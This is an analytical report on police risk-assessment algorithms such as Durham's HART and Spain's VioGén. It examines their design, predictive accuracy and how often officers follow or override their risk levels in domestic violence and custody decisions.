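Durham Constabulary's HART graded anyone taken into custody after an arrest, whatever the suspected offence. It rated suspects high risk if they were likely to commit a serious offence, such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, within two years. Suspects likely to commit only less serious offences in that time were moderate risk, and those likely to commit no offence were low risk. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) describes the model and its first test. Urwin led the HART project at Durham and so was evaluating the force's own tool.

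HART is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. A decision tree splits cases by one fact after another until it reaches a forecast. It might split them first by whether the suspect is under 25, then by whether the last arrest was less than a year ago. The developers built 509 trees from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. Each tree used a random sample of the events and a random selection from 34 facts, so the trees differed. Most of the facts concerned the suspect's criminal history. Others included age, gender, postcode and the number of police intelligence reports, regardless of their reliability.

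For each new suspect, every tree voted for a risk level, and the level with the most votes became HART's forecast. The result could be clear or very close. A 24-year-old man with a history of violence received 414 votes for high, 87 for moderate and 8 for low. He was later arrested for murder and convicted, according to the news article *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. Another suspect, in Urwin's study, received 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. His or her forecast was low, although 311 of the 509 trees had voted for a higher level. An officer who saw only the word "low" could not have known how close the vote was.

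The developers also made some errors count more than others. Durham Constabulary most wanted to avoid giving a low grade to someone who went on to commit a serious offence, and accepted more false alarms in return. Developers can build this preference into a random forest by giving dangerous cases a larger share of the samples used to grow the trees, so that more trees vote for high. In the data used to build HART, the model graded 16.7 percent of custody events high, while a serious offence followed only 11.2 percent. It wrongly graded 2.8 suspects high for every serious offender it missed.

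Choosing this ratio is a policy decision that an officer cannot see in an individual forecast. The harm from overestimating risk also falls on different people than it does with a domestic violence tool. If VioGén overestimates a risk, police spend time protecting a woman who did not need it, and may watch a man more closely than necessary. In Durham, a moderate grade from HART made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme that offered a way to avoid prosecution, while a high grade ruled it out. If HART overestimated the risk, a suspect could therefore lose the chance to avoid a criminal record.

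Custody officers were free to reach a different decision from HART's forecast. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, give a practical reason for this. HART used only Durham's own records, while officers could also consult national databases and often knew things about a suspect that the model did not include. They also point out that the model contained more than 4.2 million decision points, so even if it had been published in full, an officer or a suspect would have learned little about why a particular forecast was high. Two of the paper's authors, Urwin and Geoffrey Barnes, had helped to develop HART.

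Unusually, Durham kept the officer's view separate from the model's forecast. In a trial in autumn 2016, custody officers had to answer two questions before making a decision: would this suspect be arrested again within two years, and if so, for a serious offence? The answers correspond to HART's three levels. The system withheld the model's forecast so that officers could not copy it. Urwin obtained 888 pairs of forecasts this way, although officers answered the questions in only about 80 percent of the cases where they should have.

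Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that the force cited the resources needed to keep the model up to date and meet legal and ethical requirements. Urwin had already found that recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham rose after the period covered by HART's training data, and suggested rebuilding the model regularly. Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI* gives the end date as 2021. The campaign group obtained figures showing that police had made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people, and it criticised Durham for using commercial postcode profiles in HART that described residents in crude ethnic and class stereotypes.

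Dutch police also used personal data to grade people by risk, but with less control over what officers did with the results. Their violence risk tool, RTI-G, had been in use since 2014 and drew on a person's gender, age and criminal record. The investigative outlet Follow the Money reported that it also used ethnic background, treating Moroccan, Antillean and Somali origins as higher risk. Police could label the people the tool picked out "security risk persons" and screen them more often. The police said officers never relied on the tool alone.

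The police withdrew RTI-G in August 2023, days after that report. According to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023), they had planned to test its validity again but decided not to because they doubted the tool was useful. A spokeswoman said it was unclear whether officers were still using it. The police therefore could not know how often officers followed it. It was also unclear whether old results remained in people's files, where they could still influence officers.

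### The tools compared

The last column of the table shows whether officers see a proposed risk level before committing to a view of their own. Only Durham's trial combined a computed level with a separate forecast by the officer.

| Tool | What sets the level | Officer's power to change it | Level visible before the officer commits to a view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén (Spain) | Weighted formula with unpublished weights | May raise it | Yes |
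| DASH (England and Wales) | Officer's judgement, with advice to grade high at 14 yes answers | Officer chooses the level | No, but the officer can count the yes answers |
| DARA (England and Wales) | Officer's judgement | Officer chooses the level | No |
| SARA:SV or B-SAFER (Norway, Sweden) | Assessor's judgement; in Norway, a specialist analyst's | Assessor chooses the level | No for the assessor; yes for colleagues who receive the level |
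| ODARA (Ontario) | Count of 13 items | None within the score | Yes, once the officer has added up the items |
| EPV-R (Basque Country) | Sum of 20 weighted items | May raise it | Yes |
| SAFVR and DYRA (New Zealand) | An assessment of unchanging facts and a scored assessment of current circumstances | Unclear | Unclear |
| HART (Durham, until 2020 or 2021) | Most votes among 509 decision trees | Could decide differently in either direction | No, in the 2016 trial |
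| RTI-G (Netherlands, until 2023) | Calculation from personal data and criminal record | Advisory only | Yes, if the officer consulted it |

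## How well do these tools predict further violence?

An officer can reasonably defer to a tool if its formula identifies dangerous men better than the officer would. If the formula does little better than chance, the officer gives up their own judgement for almost no gain.

Most published results lie between these two cases. VioGén's forms rank cases by their risk of repeat violence only slightly better than chance, and the first form alone could not identify the women who were later killed. Accuracy is hard to measure because police protection prevents some of the attacks a tool predicts, and many women never report the attacks it missed.

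### VioGén's first form

The designers built the 2016 version of the form on 6,613 complaints from 46 Spanish provinces. In *Risk factors related to intimate partner violence police recidivism in Spain*, López-Ossorio, González Álvarez and colleagues (2017) followed these cases for six months. Police learned of new violence in 7.4 percent of them. Of 65 possible indicators, 46 had a statistically significant link with repeat violence.

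The designers weighted each indicator by its odds ratio, which measures how many times higher the odds of new violence are when the indicator is present. They used their own expertise to set the cut-offs between risk levels (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, *A Twist in Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Tools*, 2021). Because they had fitted the form to these 6,613 cases, testing it on the same cases would overstate how well it predicts new violence.

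*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (López-Ossorio, Loinaz and González-Álvarez, 2019) reports a fairer test, which followed 7,147 new complaints from October and November 2016 for 320 days. Police recorded new violence in 14.3 percent of the cases, more than half of it in the first three months. The form had an AUC of 0.62, a sensitivity of 79 percent and a specificity of 35 percent. At those rates, for every 1,000 women, the form would flag roughly 113 of the 143 who faced new violence and 557 of the 857 who did not.

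| | New violence recorded | None recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 113 | 557 | 670 |
| Below the cut-off | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Total | 143 | 857 | 1,000 |

About 17 percent of the women above the cut-off suffered new recorded violence, compared with 9 percent of those below it. The form flagged 113 of the 143 repeat cases, or four in five, but mainly because it placed 670 women, two thirds of the total, above the cut-off. If police had picked 670 women at random, they would have flagged about 96 of the repeat cases.

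Splitting the women into two groups discards some of the information in the risk levels. New violence came sooner in cases with higher levels, and the levels also helped to predict serious and repeated attacks, which is useful to a police unit deciding whom to call first. But an AUC of 0.62 is below the range of about 0.67 to 0.73 that researchers consider good in this field.

The next version, VPR 5.0, has 35 factors and did slightly better. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.64, a sensitivity of 82 percent and a specificity of 34 percent. Those figures come from the interior ministry's own research office.

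The people who built the forms also ran most of these tests. According to González Álvarez and colleagues, a technical team at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid did the scientific work on the 2016 forms while ministry staff directed the project. López-Ossorio worked for the National Police and later for the ministry, and González Álvarez worked for the ministry. The developers published an AUC of only 0.62, which suggests they were not trying to exaggerate the tool's accuracy. But outsiders cannot easily check the work because the tool runs only inside the police system, a limitation López-Ossorio and colleagues acknowledge.

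In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the Eticas foundation reports that it had offered the ministry a free, confidential audit since 2018 but that no action followed. It then carried out an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, in which 80 percent of the women interviewed reported problems with VioGén. Those interviews can show how women experienced the assessment, but they don't measure how often women rated at low risk were later attacked.

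The Spanish results described here all concern older versions of the forms. More testing may come from the Crímina Centre at Miguel Hernández University in Elche. According to RUVID's *The New Viogen-2 System Will Improve Risk Assessment in Gender-Based Violence*, a team from the centre and another institute at the university won the ministry's contract to review and improve the instruments in VioGén 2.

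### VioGén's reassessments

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, including González Álvarez, studied the second form, which officers use to follow a case over time. The ministry gave them anonymised records of new cases from October 2016 to December 2017, each with two years of follow-up. After removing faulty records, they had 44,655 cases and 252,689 reassessments. About one case in five involved repeat violence, which they defined to include threats and breaches of court orders.

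For each risk level that officers recorded, the table shows how often new violence followed a reassessment and the deadline for the next reassessment under the rules at the time.

| Recorded level | Followed by new violence | Next reassessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Not appreciated | 9.6% | 60 days, only with a protection order |
| Low | 5.0% | 60 days |
| Medium | 8.1% | 30 days |
| High | 8.3% | 7 days |
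| Extreme | 13.2% | 72 hours |

The percentages make the risk levels look more alike than they are, because each covers only the time until the next form, and that time varies greatly. If officers kept to the deadlines, the extreme group had a 13 percent rate over about three days and the low group a 5 percent rate over about two months, which makes the extreme group's daily rate roughly 50 times as high.

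The figure for the lowest level may also be high because a new attack often prompted the next form. Officers had no deadline for reassessing these women unless there was a protection order. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues leave the pattern for future research.

They also give VioGén's recommendations an accuracy of 80.6 percent, but that figure largely reflects how often officers agreed with the tool. They counted a recommendation as correct if it matched the "optimal" level, and when no new violence followed, they took the optimal level to be whatever the officer had recorded. By that definition, extreme protection was optimal for a woman who was in no danger if an officer had chosen it. Officers usually kept the recommended level, which raised the tool's score.

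The definition also inflates the tool's error count. Under it, 39,269 recommendations (15.5 percent) were too low, but new violence followed only about 19,300 of the reassessments. In at least half of the supposed errors, then, the officer had raised the level and police recorded no new violence. Raising the level may have prevented an attack or been unnecessary.

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues then built a machine-learning model that also used the history of each case. It reduced the share of recommendations counted as too low from 15.5 to 11.5 percent. They describe the difference as 10,222 cases of repeat violence that could have been prevented, which overstates the benefit because some of the gain may come from predicting when officers would raise a level, and a higher level does not stop every attack. Without case history, the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over VioGén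 in avoiding recommendations that were too low, so a form that ignores this history probably wastes useful information.

### Predicting killings

López-Ossorio and colleagues tested whether the form could also predict killings by comparing 159 killings from 2006 to 2018 with 2,000 randomly chosen complaints that had not ended in death. In the data they held out for validation, VPR 5.0 alone had an AUC of 0.54, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

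They therefore built a separate homicide scale from 13 of the form's 35 factors. Each factor adds its odds ratio to the score. Suicide threats by the man add 8.1 points, economic or work problems 6.3, the woman's addiction 5.1 and the man's jealousy 1.5. A score above 3.2 counts as medium and one above 12.9 as high. A man who has threatened suicide and lost his job scores 14.4, in the high range, while a jealous, controlling man with a record of assaults scores 4.8, in the medium range.

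On the validation data, the scale had an AUC of 0.80, a large improvement on 0.54. With medium and high scores both counted as positive, it correctly classified 84 percent of the killings and 60 percent of the other cases. Police should not expect the same results in daily use.

One reason is that the scale was tested on killings that had also been used to build it. López-Ossorio and colleagues used all 159 killings to choose the factors and calculate the weights, then divided them between the development and validation samples. The validation sample did have different comparison cases.

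The two groups also differed in how many of the women had gone to the police. Every woman in the comparison group had, while only 27.6 percent of the women killed had ever reported the man. For the rest of the women killed, trained professionals filled in the form afterwards, using information from teams that review such deaths. The difference in reporting probably explains why, surprisingly, physical violence and the woman's belief that the man could kill her were both less common on the forms of women who were killed. Women often go to the police because of violence or fear, so both would be common among those who reported. The scale may therefore partly separate women who report from women who don't, but police need it to identify the dangerous cases among women who have mostly reported.

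The third problem is that killings are far rarer among the cases that police handle than in the validation sample, where they made up 10 percent of cases. Even in that sample, only 19 percent of the cases that the scale flagged were killings.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that police have 100,000 cases, 20 of which will end in a killing, and that a risk assessment tool flags 5,000 cases, including 10 of the 20. The tool would be powerful, because it finds half of the killings in a twentieth of the cases. Even so, only one flagged case in 500 ends in a killing. Among the 95,000 unflagged cases, 10 end in a killing, or one in 9,500.

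The figure of 20 killings per 100,000 cases is, if anything, higher than Spain's actual rate. Partners or former partners had killed 47 women in Spain in 2026 by 25 November, and in 34 of those cases there was no earlier complaint against the man, according to AIthropology Lab's *Quién carga con la prueba* (2026). That leaves 13 killings with an earlier complaint, compared with about 107,000 active cases.

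At its published error rates, the homicide scale would flag about 40,000 of the 100,000 hypothetical cases, including 17 of the 20 that end in a killing. Roughly one in 2,400 flagged cases would therefore end in a killing. If police acted only on high scores, they would have about 8,800 flagged cases, of which nine or ten, or about one in 900, would end in a killing.

Ignoring such an alert would still be a mistake. In the first invented example, a flagged woman is 19 times as likely to be killed as one without an alert, and that difference can justify a forensic assessment or electronic monitoring.

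### Harm among women with low ratings

In July 2024, The New York Times reported that about 8 percent of women whom VioGén had rated at negligible risk ("not appreciated" in Spanish) and about 14 percent of those rated low later reported further harm (*An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*). López-Ossorio and colleagues had earlier given an error of 8.3 to 13.7 percent for the lowest levels of VPR 5.0, so both pairs of figures may come from the same data.

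These figures suggest that "low" was misleading. In the late 2016 sample, 14.3 percent of women across all risk levels suffered new recorded violence within 320 days. If the follow-up periods were similar, a woman with a low rating faced about the average risk for someone who had reported violence. The ministry's 2025 definition, which compares her with other victims, describes her risk more accurately. But an officer who took "low" to mean that another attack was unlikely would have been wrong about one woman in seven.

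The newspaper also reported a review of 98 homicides in which VioGén had rated 55 of the victims (56 percent) at negligible or low risk, ratings that brought little police protection. This figure is not the tool's error rate, because the review left out all the women who were not killed.

The review's result could fit a tool that picks out women in more danger or one that predicts killings worse than chance, depending on how many women got low ratings. In the 100,000 invented cases, 20 women were killed, 11 of whom had been rated negligible or low, which is close to the share in the review. If police had given those two ratings to 80,000 women, about one in 7,300 of them would have been killed, compared with one in 2,200 of the women with higher ratings. The higher ratings would then pick out women in more danger, even though most of the victims had low ones. If police had given the two lowest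 ratings to only 50,000 women, about one in 4,500 of them would have been killed, compared with one in 5,600 of the others, and the tool would predict killings worse than chance.

The first situation is closer to the reassessments that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues studied, in which officers recorded one of the two lowest levels 80 percent of the time. But that is not enough to calculate the tool's real performance, because the 98 killings and the reassessments may come from different years and different versions of the forms. A woman's last rating may also have been months old when she died.

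The share of cases a tool rates as high risk doesn't show how well it predicts violence. López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review after finding that only 1 percent of active cases had a high or extreme rating. The figure justifies a closer look because so few women get the strongest protection. But the formula could be underestimating danger or correctly reserving those levels for exceptional cases. To establish which, the ministry would have to show what happened to women at each level.

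### How protection and silence affect the figures

Police can make a tool's prediction look wrong by acting on it. If an officer sends patrols in response to a high rating and no attack follows, a validation study counts the rating as a false positive, even though the patrols may have prevented an attack.

A hypothetical tool rates 100 women high risk and 100 low risk. Without protection, 40 women in the first group and 10 in the second would be attacked, which would give the tool an AUC of 0.70. If police protect the women rated high and prevent half of the attacks on them, 20 women in that group are attacked and still 10 in the other. The AUC falls to 0.60, and the share of high ratings followed by an attack drops from 40 to 20 percent, although the tool has made the same predictions.

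VioGén's AUC of 0.62 may therefore understate how well it identifies danger. Nobody can tell by how much from that figure alone, because a weak tool with ineffective protection could produce the same result. Researchers could investigate this by comparing women with similar scores but different protection. González Álvarez and colleagues expected more repeat violence among women whom the form had rated at risk but who had received less protection or none. Women scoring just above and just below a cut-off would make a better comparison, because they differ much more in protection than in danger.

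Protection can also make a tool look better than it is. Police who often check on a woman and monitor the man are more likely to notice that he has breached a court order. If they record more breaches in high-risk cases than in low-risk ones because they look harder, the high rating will seem more accurate.

Unreported violence mostly hides cases where the tool rated the risk too low. If a woman with a low rating is attacked again and tells nobody, the rating counts as correct. López-Ossorio and colleagues (2017) cite survey data suggesting that Spanish authorities learn of only about 28.5 percent of partner violence. That figure covers women in general. Women who have already gone to the police may be more willing to go again, or less willing if the first report went badly.

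Other research suggests how many repeat attacks official records may miss after a first report. Reviews of men who had abused their partners found repeat violence in 21 percent of cases when researchers used official records, and in 35 percent when they asked the partners. So an unknown number of the women whose low ratings count as correct were attacked again. If police also contact women with low ratings less often, those women have fewer chances to mention a new attack, and the records will make low ratings in particular look more accurate than they are.

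### The developers' replies to critics

López-Ossorio and colleagues argue in their homicide study that critics are often wrong to treat the low ratings given to women who were later killed as evidence that the assessments failed. They say that killing a partner is at least partly a different phenomenon from assaulting her again, and that in many of these cases police had found few of the known warning signs. Some men who kill have no official history of violence.

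Their own results support this, since the form for repeat violence had no measurable ability to predict killings. But the results also support the critics, because the rating decided how much protection a woman received against all violence, including lethal violence. Until the ministry added the homicide scale in 2019, officers had no other automatic warning, so a woman with a low rating received light protection even if she was likely to be killed.

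The developers also reply that a correct prediction can look like a false alarm when protection prevents the violence. This is a good answer to the criticism that too many high ratings aren't followed by violence. It doesn't explain attacks on women with low ratings, because police gave those women little protection that could have affected the result.

VioGén broadly predicts further violence about as well as similar tools elsewhere, though most of those tools are only moderately accurate.

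### ODARA, SARA, EPV-R and DASH

Messing and Thaller (2013), in *The Average Predictive Validity of Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Instruments*, combined earlier studies and found an average AUC of about 0.67 for Ontario's ODARA, which uses a simple count, and 0.63 for SARA, the longer guide from which Norway's SARA:SV comes. The studies used different outcomes and follow-up periods, so this small difference may not be due to the tools alone. Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos (2024), in *Judging the algorithm*, cite another review that described the accuracy of tools for partner violence as weak to moderate.

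Valdivia and colleagues found that the designers of the Basque EPV had tested it on the same men whose cases they used to choose its questions. The tool rated more than half of the 269 severe cases as low risk. García Marcos, the judge who had granted a protection order to a woman with a low EPV-R result, came to the analysis with experience of one such error.

Police sorted the men into severe and less severe groups when the women made their complaints, and the designers tested whether the questions could reproduce that division. They did not follow the women to see who suffered further violence, so the test did not measure prediction. A tool could correctly classify an attempted killing that has already happened and still fail to predict the next one. Missing half of the severe cases is worrying in either task, and Valdivia and colleagues call for an urgent independent assessment.

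Researchers have compared DASH assessments with what happened later. Turner and colleagues report that a 2019 study led by Turner found DASH very poor at identifying high-risk victims and offenders. They later tested their own experimental model on one randomly chosen incident from 2013 to 2015 for each pair of people, to see how well it predicted serious harm in the following year. They defined serious harm as violent or sexual offences at least as serious as an assault with injury. The model's AUC was 0.75 for partners and former partners and 0.76 for other family members, both significantly higher than the AUCs for officers' DASH grades.

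The DASH questions added almost nothing to the model once it had police records and census data, but a careful interview with the victim might still yield information that the checklist misses. Turner and colleagues mention criticism of the questions' wording and of the rushed, emotional conditions in which officers ask them.

Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, found a similar result. The officers' DASH grades were less accurate than a simple rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. Such a rule can score well by predicting the most common outcome for everyone, so this result is weaker evidence against the grades than it may seem. But models based on two years of criminal records also predicted better than models based on the DASH answers, and adding the answers to the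 records helped little.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the officers. When an officer graded a victim high, other services could prevent the attack, which made the grade look wrong. The models were not in use, so their high predictions did not trigger protection unless the officer had also graded the case high. Part of the gap between officers and models may therefore be due to attacks that were prevented.

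The British studies are the most relevant to whether an officer should follow a formula, because they compare a formula's results with the grades that officers chose themselves. They suggest that a formula using police records would, on average, rank victims by risk more accurately than an officer using a questionnaire at the scene. The Spanish studies don't show whether the same is true of VioGén, because they compare its risk levels with later violence but not with the levels that officers would have chosen without it.

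## How often do officers follow the tools, and where do the figures come from?

The best-known figure is that Spanish officers follow their risk assessment tool 95 percent of the time. It comes from a 2014 doctoral thesis, so it predates the form that Spanish police adopted in 2016 and every version since. A rough calculation from later records puts agreement at about 90 to 93 percent. Most of the available figures for other police tools measure something different, so they can't show whether Spanish officers accept the proposed risk level unusually often.

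### A thesis from inside the ministry

In the interior ministry's 2018 book on VioGén, González Álvarez and colleagues write that officers' agreement with the system's automatic result is usually very high, "of the order of 95%". They cite a thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid, which they list as unpublished. At the end of each assessment, they explain, the system shows a summary of the officer's answers and prompts the officer to agree or disagree with the result. An officer who disagrees assigns another level and gives reasons, which the ministry can use to improve the system.

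Zurita Bayona worked in the ministry office that managed VioGén and contributed to the 2018 book. He was well placed to use the system's own records, but the number doesn't come from an independent check.

The book gives the 95 percent rate but not the period, the number of assessments, the police forces or the method. The data must date from between July 2007, when VioGén began, and 2014. Officers were still using older forms, VPR 3.1 and VPER 3.0, for their ordinary work when the ministry began testing new ones in August 2015. The 95 percent figure therefore can't describe how officers responded to the forms that came out of that trial, or to the homicide scale that followed in 2019.

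It also matters how many assessments the thesis covered. Zurita Bayona (2013), in *La lucha contra la violencia de género*, counted 1,164,787 from the system's launch to the end of March 2013. If the thesis covered all of them, a rate of 95 percent would mean about 58,000 disagreements, enough to study in detail. If it covered a random sample of 400, the true rate could lie between about 93 and 97 percent. The phrase "of the order of" is consistent with either case.

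It also isn't clear whether the rate describes first assessments, reassessments or both. An officer completing a first assessment may have met the woman an hour earlier, while one doing a reassessment may have followed her case for months. Reassessments far outnumber first assessments, so a combined rate would mostly describe reassessments. Journalists usually take the figure to describe first assessments at the police station.

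It is also unclear what counts as agreement. An officer might see the summary, notice a wrong answer, correct it and accept the new result. Counting only officers' final replies would make this an agreement, although the officer had rejected the first result. Counting every result the system displayed would make it one rejection and one acceptance.

### From "agreement" to "the system decides"

González Álvarez and colleagues mention the 95 percent figure while defending the officer's role. They argue that the estimate does not rest on a machine alone, because the officers who investigated a case can correct the result. Elsewhere in the book, they describe the process as mostly actuarial, ending in a "light" expert judgement. Later writers used the 95 percent figure to argue that officers had very little role.

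The figure reached English-speaking readers through AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020), which reported that a 2014 study had found officers "stuck to the automatic outcome" in 95 percent of cases. The article gave the study's date but did not identify it as a ministry employee's thesis. It also replaced "agreement", which suggests that the officer had a view, with "stuck to", which leaves that open.

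In the summary of the external audit it began in 2021, Eticas states that officers keep the automatic score in 95 percent of cases and concludes, "Therefore, it is the system that decides" which protection each woman gets. Eticas goes directly from the count to this explanation of it. It gives no source for the count, but displays it beside two results from the audit's own interviews, the share of women who reported problems with VioGén and the share who knew their risk score. A reader could easily take all three for findings of the audit. The Markup, for example, credited the 95 percent figure to Eticas.

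A 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star, instead attributed the figure to officials, who said Spanish police accept the risk scores about 95 percent of the time. The story uses the present tense and gives no year or sample. The officials may have had a new count, but because the number is identical, they more likely repeated the old one, which had been in the ministry's own book for six years. The figure appears in an account of a country "dependent on an algorithm", where it was hard to tell the software's recommendations from human decisions.

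The 95 percent figure appears in a ministry book, an audit, a news investigation and a campaign group's article, but these accounts rest on one measurement, or two at most, so they are not four separate confirmations. None of them covers the protocol in force since June 2025, and the old rate may not apply to it. The 2025 reform removed the lowest of the five levels, for instance, so officers can no longer disagree with the tool about whether a case belongs in that level or the one above.

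### Which changes the figure covers

Accounts differ on what officers were free to do. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas both say officers could increase the score. González Álvarez and colleagues say officers assigned whichever level they considered most appropriate. If their book is right about the rules at the time, the remaining 5 percent included reductions as well as increases.

A court case supports the book's version. In September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a Spanish national court, found the interior ministry liable because the Civil Guard had poorly protected a woman who reported her husband. According to *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023), the algorithm had rated her risk as low. The officers made no further enquiries and recorded the risk one level lower, as "not appreciated". A judge cited that recorded level among the reasons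 for refusing her a protection order, and her husband killed her a month later.

The New York Times describes what appears to be the same case, involving a 26-year-old woman near Seville in 2016, but reports that VioGén itself had rated the risk as negligible. The two accounts can't both be right. The newspaper may have assumed that the software produced the level in the file, or Del Pozo Pérez may have misread the judgment. If Del Pozo Pérez is correct, one of the best-known errors attributed to the algorithm was actually an override, and officers in 2016 could lower a level, at least in practice, although today's rule only allows them to raise it.

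The same confusion could affect other figures, such as the newspaper's finding that 55 of 98 women later killed had negligible or low ratings. That finding came from reports by a judicial agency. If those reports gave the level in the police file, some of the ratings were set by officers rather than the tool. Officers override the tool so rarely that this would probably change only a handful of the 55, but it is still a reason for files to keep the automatic level and the recorded level separate.

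### A check against later records

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues designed their study of VioGén reassessments to test accuracy, but it also allows a rough estimate of how often officers departed from the tool after 2016. They treated the officer's recorded level as correct whenever no new violence followed.

By that standard, 39,269 of the 252,689 recommendations were too low, and new violence can explain at most about 19,300 of them. In the other 20,000 or so, the officer must have recorded a higher level. Officers therefore raised the level in at least 8 percent of reassessments and agreed with the tool in no more than 92 percent.

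The study counted 80.6 percent of recommendations as correct and 15.5 percent as too low, leaving 3.9 percent that were too high. In most of these, the officer had probably recorded a lower level and no violence followed. Subtracting these reductions lowers agreement on reassessments further, to about 88 percent.

To compare this with a rate for all assessments, we have to add back the first assessments. If each of the study's 44,655 cases had one first assessment and officers accepted all of those results, overall agreement would have been about 93 percent with only increases in risk level counted, and about 90 percent with the probable reductions included. If officers also changed some of the first results, the rate was lower.

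This estimate assumes that the recorded level differs from the recommendation only when an officer changed it. If the software sometimes adjusted a level by an automatic rule, or if the records contained errors that the researchers did not remove, officers made fewer changes than the calculation suggests. But unlike the 95 percent figure, the estimate covers a known period and a known number of cases. By this estimate, officers accepted the great majority of results but departed from the tool up to twice as often as the 95 percent figure implies.

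When González Álvarez and colleagues checked the 2016 forms on new cases, the share of cases at each level on the reassessment form differed somewhat from what they expected based on the original validation. They were not surprised, and attributed the difference largely to the officers who carry out reassessments, who use the system according to "their best judgement and experience". The developers expected experienced officers to influence the results at this stage, either through their answers or by changing the level.

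### Figures for other tools

The 888 pairs of forecasts from Durham's 2016 trial of HART measure how often two separate assessments agreed, not how often officers accepted or overrode a recommendation.

The two kinds of rate can differ widely even with the same officers and the same tool. In an invented example, British officers and a model separately assess 100 suspects and choose the same level for 60 of them. The officers then see the model's levels and switch to them in 35 of the 40 cases where they had differed. The separate forecasts match in 60 percent of cases, but the officers' final choices agree with the displayed level in 95 percent. Someone comparing the first figure with a 95 percent rate from another country might conclude that British officers were far more independent, when the only difference was whether officers had seen the model's level before answering.

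For DASH, a meaningful compliance rate would cover only the cases with 14 or more yes answers, where the advice is to grade the risk high. Suppose a force completes 1,000 forms, 100 of them have at least 14 yes answers, and officers grade 70 of those 100 as high. The officers followed the advice in 70 percent of the cases where it applied. If the force instead divided the 30 departures by all 1,000 forms, it could report 97 percent compliance.

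The DASH rate would also count only cases where officers graded the risk lower than the form advises. An officer who grades a woman as high risk after five yes answers is using the discretion the form provides, so her case would not count as a departure. VioGén proposes a level in every case, so an officer who raises it has overridden the tool.

Norway's figures measure how often police followed the instruction to assess risk at all. In 2018, six Norwegian police districts used SARA:SV in fewer than 40 percent of partner violence cases, and one used it in only 24 percent. These figures can't show how often police followed a recommended risk level, because SARA:SV leaves the choice of level to the assessor.

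A high agreement rate means less when officers rarely use the tool. If they complete the form in a quarter of cases and always accept the proposed risk level, the agreement rate is 100 percent, even though the tool had no influence on the other cases. Spain requires an assessment in every case police learn of, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because officers first have to recognise a report as gender violence.

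Neither the Basque police, for EPV-R, nor the Dutch police, for RTI-G, can supply a rate to compare with VioGén's.

The table sets out what each figure counts, or would have to count.

| Tool | What is counted | Out of | Changes it can detect | Did the assessor see a proposed level first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, 2014 thesis | Agreement with the automatic level | Not stated | Probably increases and reductions | Yes |
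| VioGén, estimate from later records | Recorded levels that differ from the automatic one | 252,689 reassessments | Increases and probable reductions | Yes |
| HART, 2016 trial | Matches between the officer's forecast and the model's | 888 pairs | None, because the officer forecast separately | No |
| DASH | Grades below high despite 14 or more yes answers | Cases with at least 14 yes answers | Reductions only | No, but the officer could count the answers |
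| SARA:SV in Norway, 2018 | Cases in which police carried out an assessment | Partner violence cases | None, because the tool proposes no level | No |

Only the two VioGén figures measure the same thing, and they differ in period, form version and probably method. The gap between them could mean that officers became more willing to depart from the tool after 2014, that the newer forms gave them more reason to, or that Zurita Bayona counted differently from Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues.

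### Breakdowns that are rarely published

A single national agreement rate mostly reflects the most common cases, which in Spain are low risk. According to Zurita Bayona, VioGén had 15,756 active cases at the end of March 2013, of which 12,758 were low risk, 2,855 medium, 139 high and 4 extreme. If officers had rejected the automatic level in all 143 high and extreme cases and accepted it in every other case, the national agreement rate would still have been 99 percent, whereas separate rates for each level would have shown that officers never accepted a high or extreme rating.

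The direction of officers' changes to the risk level matters for the same reason. If officers change the level in five of 100 cases, the agreement rate is 95 percent whether those five women get more protection or less. None of the accounts of the Spanish figure reports increases and reductions separately.

The figures also don't break the rate down by officer or unit. In March 2013 the system had 37,086 authorised users, of whom 29,644 belonged to the two national forces. Those forces' specialist units for family violence, victim protection, and crimes against women and children had 2,141 members in total. A national rate could therefore combine specialists who change one result in five with a much larger number of officers who change almost none. It could also hide a station where nobody has overridden the tool in years, which a supervisor would presumably want to know about.

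Change over time is also hard to track. Police and government officials told The New York Times that officers were sceptical of VioGén at first and only later made it part of everyday work, so the rate at which they followed it may have risen during the years the thesis covers. The form has also changed. Juan José López Ossorio, who developed the homicide scale, told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled after the ministry introduced the scale in March 2019. Officers who had often raised medium ratings may have had less reason to do so afterwards. Yearly figures, marked with each change of form, would show whether they raised them less often.

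The most useful missing figure is what happened to the women after officers kept or changed the tool's risk level. Women have died after both decisions. Near Madrid in January 2022, police accepted a low rating for a woman whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a shoe rack, and he killed her seven weeks later. In the court case that Del Pozo Pérez describes, officers lowered an already low rating, and that woman also died. To learn whether overrides improve on the tool, researchers would need to know what happened after every case in which an officer changed the level, and after similar cases in which the officer kept it.

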